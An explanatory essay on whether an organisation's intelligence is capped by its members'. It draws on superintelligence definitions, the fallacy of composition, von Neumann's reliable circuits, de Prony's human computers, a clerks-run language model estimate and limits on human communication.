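# Whether the intelligence of an organisation is limited by the intelligence of the people who run it

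## What would it mean for an organisation to be more intelligent than its people?

An organisation is a group of people who work together under shared rules, roles, records and tools. Large organisations, such as companies and states, design aircraft, run courts and keep accounts for millions of people, none of which one person could do alone. Some writers conclude that organisations are intelligent in their own right, and a few call them superintelligent, a word that otherwise mostly refers to hypothetical machines far more capable than any human. Critics answer that only humans do an organisation's thinking, so it cannot be more intelligent than the people who run it.

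Both sides can be right if they mean different things by "intelligent" or "run", and much of the dispute is about these definitions. But it also involves questions that researchers can answer with experiments.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter examined more than seventy definitions of intelligence while developing their own. Their paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* informally defines intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this definition among the closest to a consensus.

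Legg and Hutter's definition is convenient for organisations because it depends only on performance, not on whether a company has an inner life. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), it applies equally well to humans and artificial agents. It is also demanding, since an agent must cope with a range of situations that nobody could wholly anticipate, and success at one fixed task counts for little.

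Superintelligence is a higher standard. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in the discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group*, uses a slightly looser definition, in which the intellect has to outperform humans by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". The term therefore usually means a system that far outperforms the best individual humans in nearly every field, although Google DeepMind defines it more strictly.

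Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the system is a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Yet Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The point about poor performance is empirical and a good one. The claim that such groups are not intellects is harder to reconcile with a definition that allows so many kinds of system. If networked computers can form one intellect, it takes an argument to show that networked people cannot.

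The 2014 book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, described in the chapter summary *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that divide into parts. Adding more intellects or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. The wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, adds that it must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. The chapter summary compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

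AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives an example of each form. A speed superintelligence might program an operating system in one minute. Designing every part of a smartphone suits the collective form, since thousands of people can each take a piece. The example for quality is Einstein, because ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Einstein was human, so the example only points towards quality superintelligence. Corporations come closest to the collective form, but AISafety.info notes that Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group.

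### The claim that superintelligences already exist

The most cautious version of the claim about corporations and states comes from the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. Kuipers argues that corporations are intelligent agents as a leading AI textbook defines the term. They have goals, hold knowledge (partly in databases and memos but mostly in the heads of their staff), draw inferences through business procedures, and act. The same goes for governments, unions and churches. As evidence that such an agent is distinct from even its most powerful members, he points out that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. But he does not call corporations superintelligent. He thinks they lack imagination, the ability to envision something that does not yet exist, and he rates individual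 humans far above them at innovative design.

In *Emergences*, the inventor and computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2019) goes further and calls corporations and nation states existing superintelligences. He describes them as hybrids of people and technology that are "superpowerful in some senses, not in every way", and says they have developed goals that no longer match those of their founders, owners or staff. A large corporation can track the details of bills going through Congress, which no individual can do, and still be very dumb in other respects. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) had already grouped governments and corporations as "semi-autonomous constructions" that people designed to serve them.

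Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, makes the broadest claim. The abstract for his November 2025 talk at Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, lists religions, corporations, markets and democracies as "the real superintelligences". The Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here—and It’s Social* (2025) attributes the same view to him a month later. He calls them superintelligences because they show capabilities "that humans do not have on their own", according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. One of his examples is Kaizen, the post-war Japanese manufacturing system. Managers gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers became better at improving their own step. Weyl judges intelligence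 less by whether a system completes a task as a human would than by whether it monitors its own functioning and responds to new information.

These claims differ, and only some of them conflict with Bostrom. Having capabilities that people lack on their own is a weak requirement, which even two people carrying a piano meet. Hillis's version is more interesting, but he describes corporations as very dumb in some ways, so they would not meet the 1998 definition, which requires being much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles points out that SpaceX can design a better rocket than any individual engineer could, which makes it a superintelligence at rocket design, but only in the sense that a calculator is a superintelligence at arithmetic.

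The AI-safety writer Luke Muehlhauser raised a similar worry about range, noting that organisations are rarely the best at composing music, proving theorems and playing the stock market all at once. The blog post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* reports the remark and answers that only skills relevant to an entity's own goals should count, so an oil company has no need to write symphonies. The answer has some force, but a narrow enough goal would let almost any device qualify as intelligent, and a "wide range of environments" was central to Legg and Hutter's definition.

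The remaining claim, that organisations outperform every individual at some important tasks, is modest, and hardly anyone disputes it. Even Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, which argues against likening the two, grants that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. The open question is how far this advantage can extend, particularly to strategy, judgement and invention, and what would stop it.

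### The objection and the reply

A fairly strong objection is that an organisation has no thoughts except those its people have. Somebody has to think of every idea it acts on, and somebody has to see that the idea is good. Hiring more people only adds more thinking of the same kind. Muehlhauser argued similarly that organisations share human limitations because they consist of humans, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

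The reply accepts the premise but denies that the conclusion follows. A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons, each passing on signals roughly a hundred times a second by Bostrom's estimate. No single neuron understands physics, but some brains do. Similarly, a transistor only switches a current, but a language model running on billions of transistors can summarise a book. So a limit on every part need not be a limit on the whole. On this view, an organisation's intelligence depends on its structure, which includes who does what, who tells whom, what people write down, and how separate contributions become one decision.

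Kuipers applies the analogy to the firing of Jobs. Viewed from outside the company, the office politics among senior managers was how Apple made a decision, much as competing signals in a brain determine which neuron becomes active.

### Four limits in one objection

"The people who run it" may mean the leaders, such as a chief executive, a board or a cabinet, or it may mean the whole staff, since they do the work. The claim that leaders set the limit is weaker than it looks, because it is unclear how far leaders do run large organisations. Kuipers observes that a chief executive keeps the job only while his or her actions seem consistent with the corporation's goals, and Hillis thinks that such systems are too complex for any individual to control. If the phrase means the whole staff, the limit could be the ability of the best of them, the reach of human thought in general, or merely human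 speed. These three claims and the one about leaders need to be tested separately.

The leader limit is the claim that an organisation cannot be more intelligent than the people who make its decisions. Miles argues that it is not enough for someone in the company to have a great idea, because the people at the top must also recognise it as great. Their judgement therefore limits the strategic intelligence of the whole organisation. To refute this, one would need an organisation that chooses well on questions where its leaders, deciding alone, would choose badly, and it would have to do so regularly, since a single success might be luck. The evidence would be stronger if the leaders could not tell the good proposals from the bad ones and the organisation still acted on the good ones.

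The best-member limit is the claim that an organisation cannot outperform its most able member on a task. Miles gives the example of the computer strategy game StarCraft. A corporation that had to win at it would hire the best player it could find and play only as well as that player, since a team of fairly good players sharing control of one army would lose to a single very good one. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 and predicts the same result, adding that corporations are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee". This limit is the easiest of the four to test, by comparing the group's score with the best score any member gets alone. One solid result in which the group did better would refute the limit as a universal law, but it might still hold for StarCraft and fail for rocket design, so it is more useful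 to find out which tasks it fails on.

The human limit is the claim that an organisation of humans cannot reach anything beyond human thought. In Miles's version, a team of a thousand that always picks its best suggestion will do very well but will never come up with an idea that no human could think of. It is hard to say what would count against this. No engineer could design a SpaceX rocket alone, so the rocket already exceeds any one mind, but a defender can reply that somebody thought of each part. A fair counterexample would be a result that plainly works and that no single person could have found, or could follow from beginning to end, in a lifetime of trying. If the defender then claims only that a human took each step, the limit becomes nearly certain for people working without machines, but we can infer little from it about what the whole organisation can achieve.

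The last limit is speed. An organisation of humans cannot react, or reason step by step, faster than a human. People can split up a parallel task and work on the parts at the same time, but in a serial task each step needs the result of the one before. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers far sooner than one person can, because each takes a hundred. They cannot divide up a simulation in the same way, because whoever works out second 100 has to wait for the result of second 99. Miles concludes that corporations can have superhuman throughput (the amount of work finished in a given time) but not superhuman latency (the delay before a single piece of work comes out).

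*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of the retailer Target. An employee can step in at once, but only at the speed of one person. Any intelligence the company adds comes from months or years earlier, when it worked out procedures and put someone by the door.

An organisation would refute the speed limit if it finished a serial task sooner than its quickest member could. A trading firm seems to do this when its computers respond to a price before any trader has seen it. Miles sets such cases aside by assuming that corporations do not use AI systems, whereas *Intelligence explosion in organizations* deliberately counts information technology as part of the organisation. If tools belong to the organisation, the speed limit applies only to the steps that go through a person, and the number of those steps varies enormously between organisations.

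The four claims are not equally strong. An organisation that went beyond human thought would also have outdone its best member and its leaders, since leaders are members and members are human. But a firm can be wiser than a mediocre chief executive and no wiser than its best analyst. A very slow organisation could in principle break these three limits without breaking the fourth, speed. Even an organisation that broke all four on some task would not be superintelligent, because superintelligence requires a large margin over humans in nearly every field.

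### Intelligence and power

None of these tests works if every victory counts as proof of intelligence. An organisation may beat a person because it has more money, more workers or the law on its side, as when a tax office collects what a genius owes. Kuipers notes that a corporation has no fixed lifespan, so it can earn compound interest over many decades, and that laws passed over the past century and a half have given corporations a commanding economic position over individuals. Hillis describes a feedback loop in which corporations gather resources and use the resulting power to gather more. These claims may be true, but they are evidence of power rather than intelligence.

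Legg and Hutter's definition does not separate intelligence from resources. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they consider rival definitions that build in limited resources and call the addition "either superfluous, or wrong", because all that matters is whether an agent performs well across a wide range of environments. *AGI Safety Literature Review* points out that the measure therefore tracks control, because when two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. Inferring intelligence from getting one's way is safe only if both sides start with similar means, and a corporation and a citizen seldom do. Wealth may come from good thinking in the past, but it may equally come from luck or a monopoly.

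Extra people are harder to discount than extra money, because people also think. The research group AI Impacts, in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, distinguishes several ways in which groups outperform individuals. One is aggregation. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, but no patient gets better therapy as a result. Other mechanisms improve the answer itself. People catch each other's mistakes before the group wastes time on them, and when they average their separate estimates of a quantity, the random errors tend to cancel out.

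A sharper test is synergy, which occurs when a group does better than its best member would do alone on the same task. Using the same task removes much of the effect of power from the comparison, since neither a large budget nor legal authority helps anyone solve a logic puzzle in a laboratory. Because the comparison is with the best member, a group cannot pass just by having one exceptionally able person in it.

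The definition of synergy does not control for labour. Four people who work for an hour put in four hours and bring four memories and four chances of a good first idea, while the best member working alone for that hour has one of each. If the four win by dividing up a long list, the result meets the definition but only repeats the case of the ten therapists. A stricter experiment would give the best member four hours, or would compare the group with four people who work separately and combine their answers only at the end. However, extra time will not give one person what the other three know. Whether to equalise knowledge as well depends on what the experimenter wants to find out. Giving everybody the same facts beforehand is right for studying the effect of discussion, but probably not for studying whether an organisation can out-think its people, because one of the main things organisations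 do is bring together knowledge that no member has in full.

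## If every part is limited, must the whole be limited too?

People who object that an organisation cannot out-think its members usually argue from two premises: every thought an organisation has is a thought of some member, and no member can think beyond human ability. They conclude that no organisation can think beyond human ability. The conclusion does not follow, because both premises could be true even if many human thoughts, suitably combined, amounted to something no human could manage. The argument also needs the premise, seldom stated, that no system is more intelligent than its most intelligent part. The best-member limit depends on the same premise. The leader limit depends on a similar one, that no system is more intelligent than the part that makes its final choice.

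It is often a mistake to infer that a whole has a property because all its parts do. Logicians call this the fallacy of composition. Open Education Alberta's logic textbook, *Formal vs. Informal Fallacies*, gives the example of a gymnastics team whose members each weigh less than 110 pounds, although the team as a whole weighs far more. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) takes another example from the philosopher Trudy Govier. One farmer gains by grazing cattle on a shared pasture, but it does not follow that all the farmers would gain if they all did so, since the cattle might strip the grass.

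Some properties, however, do pass from parts to whole. Fallacy Files, a website about logical errors, gives the example that a thing is visible if all its parts are. Invisibility does not pass on, because visible objects are made of atoms too small to see. An upper limit on each part may or may not limit the whole. A crate of books can weigh more than any book in it, but a convoy cannot exceed 60 miles an hour if none of its lorries can. So naming the fallacy does not answer the objection. The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro (2013), in *Debts, Oligarchies, and Holisms*, even denies that it is a distinctive kind of error, and attributes at least some cases to oversimplification. Whether intelligence is like weight or speed in this respect depends on how the parts work together.

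### Neurons and transistors

The third premise is false as a universal rule, because brains are more intelligent than their neurons and language models are more intelligent than their transistors. These examples show that a whole can far exceed its parts if it has the right structure. Having many parts is not enough, since a liver also consists of billions of cells and is not intelligent. The examples do not show that any actual organisation exceeds its members, because a given company may or may not have the right structure.

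The two comparisons also support different conclusions. A transistor does the same thing whether the chip is running a language model or a payroll. The model's skill lies in its parameters, billions of numbers adjusted automatically during training, and the transistors only carry out the arithmetic. A neuron does more. It combines signals from many other neurons, and its connections strengthen or weaken with experience, so the parts that do the brain's processing also store what it has learned. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch argued in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that one can imagine a real neuron computing any logical function of its inputs, of which there are 256 for three inputs alone.

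The transistor comparison shows that parts with no grasp of a task can perform it if they have the right instructions, but it doesn't explain where the instructions come from. The neuron comparison shows that parts can together develop a skill that nobody wrote down. An office of clerks working from a manual is like the chip, while a firm whose staff gradually learn whom to ask, whom to trust and what to pass on is a little more like the brain. Anyone who thinks that organisations are intelligent in their own right probably needs the neuron comparison, but it is harder to justify. Evolution and years of learning shaped the connections in a human brain, and training adjusts a model's parameters an enormous number of times, whereas most companies are reorganised only every few years.

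### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Mathematicians have worked out exactly how a whole can be more reliable than its parts. Suppose three components each answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the system goes with the majority, it is wrong only when at least two components are. The chance that a particular pair is wrong and the third component is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009, and there are three such pairs, which makes 0.027. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time. If each component has an error rate of p, the majority's error rate is 3p² − 2p³.

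But whatever counts the votes may be unreliable too. Claude Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, called this a "Who will watch the watchman" situation. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed that if the counter errs with probability e, the error rate of the result is e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³). With a counter that errs 1% of the time, the three components above give an error rate of 3.7%. Taking majorities of such majorities lowers it to 1.4%, then to just under 1.1%, and eventually to about 1.03%. It can never fall below 1%, because the last counter alone errs that often. If the counters err more than one time in six, repeated voting pushes the error rate towards 50%.

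This limitation has the same form as the leader limit. The system's answer passes through one final component, so it can be no more reliable than that component, however good the rest of the system is. Von Neumann called the limitation "apparent" because he could avoid it by having no final component. He replaced each wire with a bundle of thousands of wires, and each component with thousands working side by side. A bundle counts as yes if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal, and as no if at most 7% do. After every operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and recombines them in small groups, which moves a bundle at 95% agreement back towards 100%. For components that err once in 200 operations, he estimated that a bundle of 1,000 wires would fail about 3% of the time and a bundle of 10,000 less than once in a billion operations.

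This method requires a great many components. A typical bundle needs about 20,000 wires, which was impractical with the vacuum tubes of 1952, but von Neumann thought it could work with neurons. Shannon reported that with 60,000-fold redundancy, a machine as complex and fast as the brain could run for a hundred years with about one error. But if the components err more than about once in a hundred operations, no bundle is large enough to make the machine reliable. According to McCulloch, von Neumann was unhappy with the result because he had to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

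Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, did better with a different component. A relay is a switch that closes when it receives a signal. Connect two relays in series, so that current flows only if both close, and put a second such pair alongside, so that either pair will do. If each relay fails to close 10% of the time when it should, the group of four fails only 3.6% of the time. If each closes 10% of the time when it should not, the group does so only 2% of the time. Moore and Shannon showed that with enough relays, properly arranged, a circuit can be as reliable as anyone likes, however unreliable the relays are. (They do have to respond to the signal somewhat. A relay that closed just as often without one would be useless.)

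So a whole can be more reliable than any of its parts, including those that make decisions, provided that no single part makes the final decision. A person who signs off everything in an organisation is its final component, but an organisation with a thousand branch managers who each act on their own reading of the same reports has no such component, at least for the decisions they take themselves.

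Reliability is only part of intelligence, though. Von Neumann's circuits compute a function that the designer has already chosen, and redundancy only reduces their mistakes. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but colleagues often make the same mistake because they had the same training or read the same memo. Such shared mistakes matter a great deal when people vote on uncertain questions.

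### Systems made of people

Neurons and relays are not people, so a defender of the objection can still make the narrower claim that no system made of people is more intelligent than its most intelligent member. We can test this claim by looking at systems in which people play the role that relays play in a circuit.

In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of new mathematical tables to go with the revolutionary government's decimal units. They included some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian Lorraine Daston (2017) recounts how de Prony read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. De Prony described three sections of workers in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*. Four or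 five mathematicians worked out the formulas, and seven or eight calculators turned these into numbers for the third section to work from. The workers in the third section knew only elementary arithmetic. Daston puts their number at seventy or eighty, although surviving payrolls suggest it was closer to twenty at any one time.

The workers used the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are separated by gaps of 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 more than the one before. The next gap must be 9, so the next square is 25. Someone who has never heard of squaring can continue the table for ever by adding. Logarithms are less regular, but the method is accurate enough over a short stretch, and the calculators supplied new starting values before the error grew too large. Each worker did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day, and the project did all its sums twice to catch mistakes.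 De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from "those who had the most limited intelligence".

The workers produced tables that none of them could have devised, and might even have done the work less well had they been cleverer. But the mathematicians at the top understood the whole method and could have computed any entry themselves. The organisation surpassed them only in quantity, so it is no counterexample to the best-member limit. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, Babbage concluded from such work that dividing mental labour lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each step requires.

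Someone has to supply the skill, and Daston thinks the calculators in the middle deserve the most attention, because they broke the mathematics down into steps that anyone could follow. She finds the same pattern in the 1930s at the British Nautical Almanac, which published astronomical tables for navigators. One experienced man would be told "Do the Moon Transit" and hand over the finished tables four or five months later. After calculating machines arrived, six or seven people did the job from perhaps 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing the work took up 20% to 30% of the whole calculation.

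In *The Game*, a story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov (1961), the workers do not even know what their task is. For about four hours, 1,400 young mathematicians sit in rows in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another, following rules for what to add and whom to pass the result to. The next day, the professor in charge reveals that they have been acting as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer, and have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. None of them knows Portuguese. The translation is perfect except for the last word, which is gibberish because a bored student went home early.

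The story is fiction, but people can certainly carry out a computer's steps by hand. The case counts against the first premise of the objection as well as the third. The organisation expressed a thought that no member of the crowd had while working. The word was garbled because one person was missing and the design had no redundancy, whereas Shannon noted that brains go on working remarkably well even with large parts damaged.

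A student in the story objects that no single neuron has thoughts either, and the professor mocks the idea of "machine superthoughts" floating over the stadium. Philosophers have argued about similar cases ever since. In Ned Block's 1978 example, quoted in the handout *The China Brain*, a billion people in China are connected by two-way radio and follow rules that make the whole system "functionally equivalent to you". In John Searle's Chinese room (1980), a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Defenders of the "systems reply" say that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and notes does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese.

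These disputes are about whether such a system has a mind. Both sides assume that it performs well, and the puzzle depends on that assumption. Block describes such systems in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* as entities that "look and act like people". If performance alone is the test of intelligence, we don't need to settle whether the system is conscious.

There is still the practical question of how many people it would take. Erdinç Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987) discusses an objection by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who put the number at no less than 10 to the power of 30,000,000. The number gets that large if every situation needs its own rule and every rule its own person, as in an earlier version of Block's example, where one little man's only job is to press a certain button when a certain light comes on and a certain card is showing.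 Far fewer people are needed if they perform steps of a calculation instead, as the 1,400 people in the stadium did, because the same person can help with every case.

### A language model run by clerks

The narrator of Dneprov's story handles about 75 numbers. If everyone else in the stadium handled as many, the crowd carried out roughly 100,000 steps, which is very few by the standards of a modern language model.

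A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or a piece of a word) performs about 200 billion operations per token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. If clerks with pencils did this arithmetic, each performing one operation every ten seconds without a break, a billion of them would need about 33 minutes for each token. With 100,000 clerks, roughly the staff of a very large company, each token would take about 231 days.

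Ten seconds per operation is optimistic. De Prony's workers did a thousand operations a day. At that pace, the billion clerks would need a fifth of a working day to produce one token, and the 100,000 clerks would need 2,000 working days. De Prony's workers handled longer numbers than a language model needs, but they did not have to multiply.

The estimate also ignores the time needed to pass results on and to look back over earlier text, and it assumes that nobody ever has to wait. For the billion clerks, waiting would be the main problem. A language model works in layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. Suppose there are a hundred layers, each with four long sums that must be done in order, and each sum adds up ten thousand products. Each round of additions can at best halve the quantity of numbers left, however many people help, so a sum takes fourteen rounds, plus one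 for the multiplications. That makes 6,000 rounds of ten seconds each, or nearly 17 hours per token. Most of the billion would be idle most of the time, and hiring another billion would not help. An answer of 300 tokens would take about seven months. The 100,000 clerks would each have so much work that waiting would add little to their total, but the same answer would take them about 190 years.

Correcting mistakes would add to the work. If the clerks get one operation in a thousand wrong, they make 200 million errors per token. Having three clerks do every operation triples the labour and, by the majority formula, leaves about 600,000 operations per token in which at least two of the three are wrong. They would seldom give the same wrong answer, so most of these cases would show up as disagreements and somebody could redo the operation.

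If the clerks did every step correctly, they would produce the same text as a computer running the same model. That text could include a proof that no clerk could have found or could follow. Human parts therefore set no limit in principle on the quality of what a system can produce, so even the narrower premise is false. They do severely limit speed. Quality is like the weight of the crate in the earlier examples, and serial speed is like the speed of the convoy.

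### Who wrote the rulebook?

The text would stay the same if transistors replaced the clerks, but it would change if the rulebook were replaced. This gives considerable support to the objection that the clerks contribute only labour, and that the intelligence belongs to the rulebook or whoever wrote it. But a rulebook on a shelf achieves no goals, so by the standard of performance the intelligent thing is the working system of rules and people. Rules and records are also part of an organisation by definition.

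The claim about the author is stronger, because if a human wrote the rules, perhaps the system can never do better than that human. This seems right for de Prony's tables, but the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1952) explained in *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* why it is not right in general. A designer who writes down every move in advance can only pass on his or her own skill at chess. But the designer can instead build a machine that tries random variations in play and keeps those that win. Selecting good moves is much harder than coming up with moves, and the machine does the selecting. The designer only has to specify what counts as winning, which is far easier than knowing how to win, and the selection can then continue well beyond the designer's own level of skill.

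Language models fit Ashby's description fairly well. Their developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the parameters, and nobody could explain what most of them do. The clerks' rulebook therefore has no author whose intelligence could set the limit. It draws partly on the thinking of the millions of people who wrote the training text, but none of them knew everything in the rulebook.

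The clerks could not have made this rulebook the way machines did. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of text, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens would take the billion clerks about 1.9 billion years. They can use the rules only because machines found them first. The example therefore refutes a claim about what people can carry out together, but leaves open how much an organisation could discover without such help.

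The clerks may not be an organisation in the ordinary sense. De Prony's workers surely were, and many modern offices apply rules, such as a tax code, that no one employee fully understands. But ordinary employees usually know roughly what their organisation is trying to do, and they use their own judgement when the rules do not cover a case. Even in Dneprov's stadium, the narrator has to improvise when the student beside him leaves, so he hands his numbers to the next person along. He cannot tell whether this is right because he does not know what the numbers are for, whereas a translator who saw the nonsense word would have corrected it at once.

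People who doubt that companies can be very intelligent are mostly thinking of ordinary companies, where members contribute their own ideas. The example of the clerks shows that these doubts cannot rest on logic alone, but an organisation like the clerks' makes little use of what its members know. To use their knowledge, an organisation has to let them exchange reasons, plans and half-formed suspicions, which take much longer to communicate than a binary number.

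## What limits a system whose parts are people?

People exchange reasons and plans mostly by talking and writing, which are both slow. Organisations differ from brains and language models in this and several other ways, each of which could limit how far an organisation's intelligence exceeds that of its members.

### How much people can tell each other

CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) found that speech conveys roughly 39 bits of information per second in each of the 17 languages it studied. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud, and the researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, which is lower when the syllable is easy to guess from the one before. Spanish speakers spoke more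 syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carried less information.

A listener who follows the whole sentence can guess much more of what comes next, so each letter carries less new information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put English at about one bit per letter. At that rate, a narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute conveys 13 bits per second, and a fast typist produces 10. They found similar rates for people solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded and playing StarCraft, and concluded that humans perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. If so, better equipment would not help much. According to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, even a direct brain-computer link would run at that speed.

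Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, sends about 10 bits per second, about the same as a person. The big difference is that a neuron combines the signals from all its inputs at once, while a person can follow only one speaker at a time. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects estimates ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 connections per neuron.

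A chief executive can therefore tell 10,000 employees something in a minute, but needs about four working weeks to hear one minute from each of them. The forum post *The UFAI among us* describes corporations as good at passing information down a hierarchy, poor at passing it up, and even worse at adding up small correlations. For example, a busy manager would miss a slight rise in complaints at every branch, though a neuron with thousands of inputs could pick up that kind of pattern. Surveys and accounts help only with questions that somebody thought to ask.

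The gap is wider still between larger units. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, estimated that about 6,200 nerve fibres join a typical pair of areas in the same half of the cortex. At 10 bits per second each, those fibres could carry as much information as 1,600 people talking at once. About 260 million fibres join the two halves of the brain, and at the same rate they could match nearly 70 million people talking at once. These figures are probably too high, because different fibres often carry much the same signal, but no two departments exchange information at close to these rates. Each layer of a language model also passes thousands of numbers to the next. If a layer passes 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, sending them at the speed of speech would take more than an hour for every token.

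However, counting bits understates how much people convey, because the listener already knows most of the content. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. At the Nautical Almanac, "Do the Moon Transit" took about a second to say and started months of calculation. With practice, colleagues can convey the same thing in fewer words. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment in which a pair first described an abstract figure at length, as a skater with both arms stuck out in front, and after several rounds just called it "the ice skater".

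But people attach different meanings to the same word, and they seldom notice. Among 100 people, a common noun such as "penguin" has between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings, and each speaker assumes that the others share theirs. Engineers and lawyers who have just started working together probably have the same trouble with "risk" or "finished".

### Why adding people gets harder

Slow communication matters more as a group grows, because the number of possible channels grows faster than the number of people. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible channels, one for each pair. Five people have 10, fifty have 1,225 and five hundred have 124,750.

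Suppose people work a 40-hour week, and every pair in a team has to talk for half an hour of it. In a team of ten, each person spends four and a half hours talking, and the team has 355 hours left for other work. A team of 40 has 820 hours left, the most any team can have under this rule. A team of 60 has only 630, and a team of 81 has none, because talking takes up everyone's whole week.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law* explains that the benefit of splitting up the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, but the effort of communicating and merging their work grows with the square of that number. Newcomers also take time to learn the project. Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification",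 according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tested how team size affected output in 201 open-source software projects, the largest with well over a thousand developers. After allowing for who edited whose code, they found that doubling a team cut the average member's output by 22% to 30%, depending on the measure, so the whole team still produced 40% to 56% more. If the pattern held at every doubling, a team a thousand times as large would produce roughly 30 to 85 times as much. The study measured the quantity of code, not its quality, and counted everyone who had contributed in the past 42 weeks as a member, however little they did. It also did not single out late projects, so it does not test Brooks's law in its literal form.

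Researchers disagree about the size and even the direction of team size's effect on individual output. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) defends the view that output can grow faster than the team. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study that found the same in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, although the effect weakened above ten contributors. Gote and colleagues argue that careless selection of projects can produce such results. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) supports them on the main point. It re-examined ten of their projects with four data-extraction tools and found with every tool that individual output fell as teams grew. The evidence for diminishing returns is fairly good for large teams and unclear for very small ones.

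In practice, no large organisation has everyone talk to everyone. In a hierarchy of 1,111 people where each manager has ten subordinates, there are only 1,110 links instead of 616,605 possible channels, and a message between any two people needs at most six steps. Brains also have limited connections. Rosen and Halgren point out that if neurons kept the same chance of connecting as brains got bigger, the wiring would grow with roughly the square of the number of neurons and take up too much space and energy. About half of the fibres leaving a cortical area go only to an adjacent one. The growth in possible channels is therefore a problem for any large system, and people are at a disadvantage mainly because each step between them is slow and loses a lot of detail.

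### Doing much at once but reacting slowly

Miles compares a corporation to a disk sent through the post, because both have high throughput but poor latency. The disk can deliver more data per second, on average, than a dial-up internet connection, but the first bit takes days to arrive. He thinks corporations' slow reactions are a big part of why governments can control them.

His explanation is that a system cannot react faster than its slowest component. This is true only if the signal has to pass through that component. If a branch manager is allowed to close the shop during a flood without asking head office, head office's slowness does not matter, but the decision draws only on what the manager knows. An organisation can therefore rarely react quickly and also use everything its people know.

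Brains can carry out a sequence of steps much faster than organisations can. If neurons signal a hundred times a second, a person who answers a question in half a second has time for about 50 steps in a row. If 50 colleagues each had to wait for the one before and took an hour to reply, the same number of steps would take more than six working days.

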